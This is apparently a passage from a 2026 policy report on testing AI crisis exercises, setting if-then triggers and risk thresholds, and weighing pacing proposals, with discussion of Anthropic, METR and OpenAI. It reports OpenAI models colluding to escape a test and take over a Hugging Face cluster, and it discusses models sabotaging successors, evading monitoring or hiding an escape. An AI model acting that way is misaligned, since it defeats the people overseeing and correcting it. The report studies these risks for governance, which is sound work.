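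In *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions*, Shardul Phadnis, Chris Caplice and colleagues (2015) instead asked experienced professionals to judge long-term investments before and after using scenarios. Their confidence didn't consistently rise or fall. They tended to favour an investment more after a scenario in which it proved useful, and less after one in which it didn't. Working through several scenarios also moved them towards more flexible options.

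The last study matters most for AI. It suggests that whoever chooses the scenario has a good deal of influence over what experts recommend, so an official who plays only Cyber Surprise may come away too keen on offensive cyber operations. It also gives some support to running several different games, since flexibility is valuable when the future is uncertain. None of the three studies followed a decision long enough to show whether it turned out well.

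### How to test an AI exercise

A fair test would use teams with real responsibilities, such as the emergency staff of ministries, cities, hospitals and power companies. Researchers would randomly assign half of them to play a game this year and the other half to read a briefing with the same facts, then play next year. Few teams would refuse, because all of them would eventually play. Comparing the two groups before the second one plays would show whether the game adds anything beyond the facts.

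Before the game or briefing, participants would state how likely they think several kinds of AI incident are, how sure they feel, and how they would divide a fixed budget. They would answer again a week later and six months later, because alarm may fade. Researchers would then check whether each team had written a playbook, set a trigger or moved any money.

Suppose 25% of teams that only read the briefing write a playbook within a year, compared with 45% of teams that play. Researchers would need about 90 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, or roughly 2,300 people in total at 13 to a team. That is ambitious but not unreasonable for a method that RAND has already used hundreds of times. With only 20 teams in each group, the same rates would mean nine playbooks from the teams that played and five from those that only read, a difference that could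 easily be due to chance.

To find out whether the new plans work, researchers would run a surprise drill for every team before the second group plays the game. People who didn't design the game should write the drill, or it would reward teams for having memorised the answers. Judges who didn't know which teams had played could score each team on how quickly it identified the affected systems, whom it told, and whether it took any drastic step it couldn't reverse.

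The drill could also test for anchoring. Half the playing teams might practise on a Chinese attack and half on an attack by rogue agents, and then all of them would face an attack with ambiguous evidence. If the teams that had practised on the Chinese attack blamed China much more often than the others did, the exercise would have biased their judgement, even if they said it was useful.

Researchers could also check the effect of training in real incidents, by comparing how quickly trained and untrained organisations contained the damage after an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The comparison would be misleading unless the training had been randomly assigned, because organisations that volunteer for AI exercises probably had better security to begin with.

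## When is a predicted danger reason enough to act?

A team that has practised its response still has to know when to use it. If officials restrict AI research because of a danger that never arrives, they delay useful technology and may create an unnecessary regulator. Waiting for proof is also risky, because the proof may not come until the disaster happens.

Whether to act now depends on how likely the danger is and on whether it could strike before research confirms it. Suppose a ministry can spend 5 units on a measure that would prevent 250 units of harm. The danger has a 20% chance of being real, and another year of research would settle whether it is. If the ministry waits, a real danger might strike during that year and cause the 250 units of harm. Otherwise, the ministry spends the 5 only if the research shows that the danger is real. If a real danger has a chance *q* of striking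 within the year, waiting has an expected cost of 0.2 × (250*q* + 5(1 − *q*)), or 1 + 49*q*. This exceeds the 5 units for acting now once *q* is more than about 8%. Two officials who agree on the 20% can therefore disagree about waiting if only one of them expects a clear warning before any harm.

### Evidence first, or precaution

The best argument for waiting is that rules written for a predicted danger may target the wrong thing, and nobody can check whether they work. In May 2025 David Sacks said that loss of control and widespread job losses were legitimate worries, but "hyped up to a level that there's simply no evidence for". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) also quotes his August 2026 attack on a plan to test models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He argued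 that regulators take years to approve new drugs and aircraft, and that China would win while American models awaited approval.

The queue would delay harmless models along with dangerous ones, which is a serious objection. The objection about evidence is weaker now than it was in 2025, at least for loss of control.

People who favour precaution argue that governments should not wait, because they act slowly. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. The policy framework from his company, Anthropic, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argues that laws requiring companies to describe their safety practices are no longer enough. However, slow government is also a reason to build institutions that can act quickly, which is different from imposing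 restrictions early.

People who disagree about a predicted danger can reach a partial compromise by agreeing in advance on what evidence would justify which action. Skeptics then accept a measure that may never take effect, and those who fear the danger no longer have to win the whole argument during a crisis.

### Turning a story into a trigger

An if-then commitment is a promise that if AI reaches a stated condition, a company or government will take a stated action. The condition is the trigger. To get one from a risk story, planners:

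1. break the story into steps;
2. find a sign of each step that somebody can observe;
3. fix the level at which the sign demands action;
4. prepare the action, and decide who must carry it out.

Davidson (2025) did this for automated AI research in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*. In his story, AI speeds up AI research, so dangerous abilities arrive faster than companies can make them safe. A misaligned model might also corrupt the development of its successors, or a small group might use the technology to seize power.

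Davidson considers AI very dangerous once it triples the pace of software progress, and he would act earlier, when it has doubled the pace. Software progress here means better algorithms, data and ways of using models, and excludes gains from extra chips. Suppose that each year a company normally halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. After three years, it would need an eighth as much. Making the same cut in 18 months would be twice the normal pace, and making it in 12 months would be three times the normal pace.

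| Step in the story | Observable sign | Threshold | Prepared response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do research alone | Ten research tasks that a model attempts without help | It completes five | Pause, and measure how much the model helps a few staff |
| AI speeds up progress | Computing power needed to train a model of a given ability | An eightfold fall in 18 months, plausibly because of AI | Pause unless protections are working |
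| Progress is too fast to manage | The same | An eightfold fall in 12 months | Protections must already be working |

The five-out-of-ten figure is only an illustration. The first row is there in case progress speeds up too suddenly for the second to give useful warning. Measuring over 18 months makes it less likely that one lucky discovery will cause a false alarm.

The protections include security that can stop a foreign state from stealing the model, monitoring that catches an AI sabotaging its successor, and an outside organisation that must approve major decisions. These take time to put in place. If the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo assumes for coding, progress goes from two to three times normal speed in five months. By the lead-time rule, protections that take a year to build would have to be under way seven months before progress reaches the second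 row's threshold.

The choice of warning sign matters a great deal. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees using its best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's benchmark scores were improving only about twice as fast as before. Productivity and progress are different things, but a trigger based on enthusiastic employees' own estimates would presumably go off far too early.

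### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Davidson's trigger is a capability threshold, meaning that it is defined by what AI can do. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. Most of the thresholds that companies had published by then were capability thresholds. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) pointed out that nobody had shown that these thresholds kept the danger acceptably low. They proposed starting from a risk threshold, which sets the probability at which a given amount of harm becomes unacceptable.

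Other industries have numerical limits on risk. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a plane from safely continuing its flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. For a member of the public, British nuclear regulators consider an annual risk of death from a plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

A risk threshold is more principled than a capability threshold because it forces somebody to state what level of danger is acceptable before they know which answer would be convenient. It also lets companies replace a safety measure when they find a better one. But it requires a reliable estimate of the risk, which nobody has for advanced AI, and it gives companies an incentive to underestimate that risk. Koessler and her co-authors therefore want companies to base decisions on capability thresholds and use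 risk thresholds mainly to help set them. They treat the amount of computing power used in training only as a first filter for models that need a closer look.

They also think regulators have more right than companies to set the limit, since setting it means weighing harms against benefits and deciding how much to spend on safety. A company that sets its own limit also decides how much danger other people must accept.

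### A small event tree

Planners need a probability for a story before they can compare it with a risk threshold. They can estimate one with an event tree, which starts with one event and branches at each later step according to whether that step happens. The chance of reaching the end of a branch is the product of the probabilities along it, provided that each one is conditional on the earlier outcomes in that branch.

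This probability tree for the next two years uses invented numbers. There is a 20% chance that AI doubles the pace of AI research. If it does, there is a 30% chance that a company's monitoring misses a model that is working against the company. If both happen, there is a 10% chance the model causes a disaster before anyone stops it. The chance of disaster by this route is 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.10, or 0.6%.

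| What officials learn | Calculation | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 20% × 30% × 10% | 0.6% |
| AI has doubled the pace of research | 100% × 30% × 10% | 3% |
| Monitoring would miss such a model | 20% × 100% × 10% | 2% |
| Nobody could stop such a model in time | 20% × 30% × 100% | 6% |

Learning that the last step was certain to happen would raise the total most, because that step was the least likely. Officials can't observe it unless the disaster happens, but they could run a realistic drill. If the drill went badly enough to raise the step's probability from 10% to 40%, the total would be 2.4%. Measuring the pace of research could therefore make more difference than the drill, and companies can do it continuously.

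The tree also shows how a risk threshold can determine safeguards. If the government will accept a 1% chance of disaster, the original 0.6% is tolerable, but the 3% risk once AI has doubled the pace of research is not. That doubling is then the capability threshold at which companies must cut the chance that monitoring fails from 30% to 10% before they continue.

The accuracy of the answer depends on the three guesses. If each could be half or double the true figure, the answer could be anywhere from 0.075% to 4.8%, so the risk could be above or below the government's limit. This is a good reason to follow Koessler and her co-authors' advice that risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them.

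### What other industries do

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, from December 2025, compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine probability estimates with firm requirements that rule out certain failures. An engineer can often show that a design meets such a requirement because people chose each part and know what it does. AI developers can't yet do this because training produces a system whose inner workings they don't fully understand.

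The review finds that AI risk estimates fall short in other ways:

- Most measure what a model can do in a test. That is an input to a risk estimate, which also needs the attacker's behaviour, the target's defences and the amount of harm.
- Published scenarios tend to cover one kind of danger, such as cyberattacks, and often leave out part of the route from the model to the victim.
- Many estimates ignore how one step affects another. In the small tree, a company in a race might also cut back on monitoring. If that raised the chance of missing a bad model from 30% to 60%, the total would double to 1.2%.

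The review suggests that regulators should require developers to model these routes, have independent experts audit the results, and compare them with a limit set in advance. In 2026, companies and governments had several chances to use such arrangements.

### A promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, tied safety measures to specific AI abilities, and the company promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported in November that the organisers of a statement calling Anthropic unsafe had cited that decision against it. The company had set a trigger in advance but withdrew the strongest response before the trigger was met.

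Competition makes such promises hard to keep. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes an emerging view among American developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no company can risk going first. Davidson anticipated part of this problem by letting a company break his proposed speed limit if keeping to it meant falling behind a demonstrably less cautious rival. But when the leading companies are only weeks apart, most of them could probably qualify for this exception.

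The measurements behind the trigger were also weak. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its reassuring conclusion about automated research. Anthropic's report relied on a staff survey that was too small and vague to provide much evidence about risk.

### The letter and the reply

In July, employees of the leading American AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", complaining that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of progress (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). They asked for help developing those tools. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, and they named no condition under which anyone should.

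For the Institute for Progress, Fist and Khan tried to make the idea more precise by identifying three claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that an option to slow it down would help. They considered the first claim plausible but unsettled. A simple METR model projected that AI would do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, but in August an independent benchmark from Epoch AI still showed no recent acceleration in AI's abilities.

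Fist and Khan's version of "pacing" depends on officials specifying in advance which kinds of automated research are dangerous, and at what level. They argue that people on opposing sides may be able to agree on this because many of their disputes are about predictions. Someone who thinks AI will never triple the pace of research loses little by accepting a rule that applies only if it does.

This is probably the best political argument for triggers, but Fist and Khan don't specify the number. They also don't say whether the rule should depend on the speed of research, the kind of work or something else. A government would struggle to enforce any number at present. According to the second part of their argument on Noahpinion, the law doesn't require companies to disclose most of the relevant information. The 23 low-regret recommendations are partly meant to fix that.

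### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July had worked together to escape their test and also taken over one of the company's own computing clusters. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Fist and Khan report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have since disclosed similar but less serious incidents.

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. It is unclear whether the pause followed a rule that OpenAI had set beforehand. RAND had found in 2025 that governments had no shared rule of this kind.

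A similar incident could still be a good trigger for action in the future. A rule might require the company to suspend similar tests, inform the authorities within a set number of hours and let outsiders check the repairs before it resumes. This should suit people who want evidence first, because the rule would respond to harm that has already happened. The rule could fail if a more capable model hid its escape, as the AI does in Britain's Take-Off scenario.

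American officials had already shown that they could act before an incident. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because it had similar capabilities. Officials were in effect applying a capability threshold. But if companies learn where the threshold is only when officials stop them, they can't prepare for it, and the public can't tell whether officials apply it consistently.

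### Deadlines in the White House accord

On 29 September, leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

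These are deadlines rather than triggers, because they apply whatever AI can do by then. They are easy to check, since finding out whether a company has an auditor on 1 January doesn't require measuring the pace of research. But hiring an auditor leaves open what happens when the auditor finds something alarming. The dates are also in an awkward order, since companies must hire auditors a month before the standards for the controls are due.

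It is too early to say whether the deadlines will hold. The government could turn them into triggers by using the January standards to state which audit findings would require a company to stop using a model and who could overrule that decision.

### Anthropic reaches its threshold

Events in November tested one of Anthropic's remaining triggers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the trigger's two conditions as of July. Anthropic must observe or expect its AI's capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the best rate they sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the reason for the speedup. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company planned to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development, by the time it reached this trigger.

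In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version of the report, which METR was allowed to read. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and admitted that the speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

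METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing staff. It estimated that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) points out that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the comparison includes other companies' models.

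If the interval spans the threshold of two, someone who wants proof would wait until the whole interval lay above it, while someone who favours precaution would act unless the company could show that the figure was below it. Anthropic's wording is closer to the precautionary approach, because the company needs only to "expect" the doubling and AI needs only to be a plausible cause. Whoever writes a trigger should state which side has to prove its case, or people will argue about it once they have the estimate.

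In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. On 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, a day after saying that its newest released model probably did not meet it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it relied on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Both statements can be true, since the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the company's direction.

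If METR's suspicion about July is right, the declaration came almost four months late. At double its old speed, the company would have made nearly eight months' worth of progress in that time. Anthropic had also recently changed the test. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that its thresholds had gone from simple statements to more detailed ones, and the version Cotra describes took effect in July. A company may have good reasons to refine a threshold as it learns more, but outsiders should be wary when it does so just before reaching it.

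Outsiders also can't check the result properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the details would show competitors how to go faster. His worry is reasonable, but a government inspector with legal access could see the evidence without publishing it.

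So the trigger partly worked. Anthropic let outsiders examine its claim, then declared the threshold met without waiting for certainty. But meeting the threshold no longer led to a pause. On the invented tree, a doubled pace of research raises the risk from 0.6% to 3%. If officials also concluded from the break-in at Hugging Face that monitoring fails 60% of the time rather than 30%, the risk would reach 6%. The estimate would then have risen tenfold within a year without a catastrophe.

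### Amodei's speed limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a legal framework on 30 November. It would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing further, in addition to outside checks and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next. He still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

The waiting period is more practical than a trigger based on the pace of research, because a company knows when it has finished a model and nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous. A fixed wait also addresses part of Sacks's complaint about queues, as long as the testing finishes on time.

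Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Suppose a new model would double the pace of the company's research. During a 14-day wait, the company would do 14 days' work instead of the equivalent of 28, and it could make up the difference in seven days at the new speed. The wait would therefore delay its research by only a week, and a 90-day wait would delay it by 45 days. The value of waiting depends on what problems testers can find in that time and whether they can then stop the company.

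The delay of at least six weeks to Anthropic's next training run is longer, but no particular incident prompted it. The company's leaders chose it and could presumably reverse it just as freely.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to Amodei's earlier essay by asking whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, especially when Amodei's own company, Anthropic, was winning the race. This is a strong objection to voluntary waits, but a much weaker one to a law that also binds Anthropic. Sacks would rely on product liability instead. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's answer that companies need regulation as well as liability, and that obeying the new rules shouldn't protect them from being sued. Mowshowitz agrees, but considers even Anthropic's best safety practices "woefully inadequate".

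Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further, with a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. With a permanent ban, regulators wouldn't have to decide when to start slowing down, but they would still need a threshold. They would have to recognise an uncontrollable AI before a company finished building it, based on an earlier sign such as the pace of automated research or a model's ability to escape its tests.
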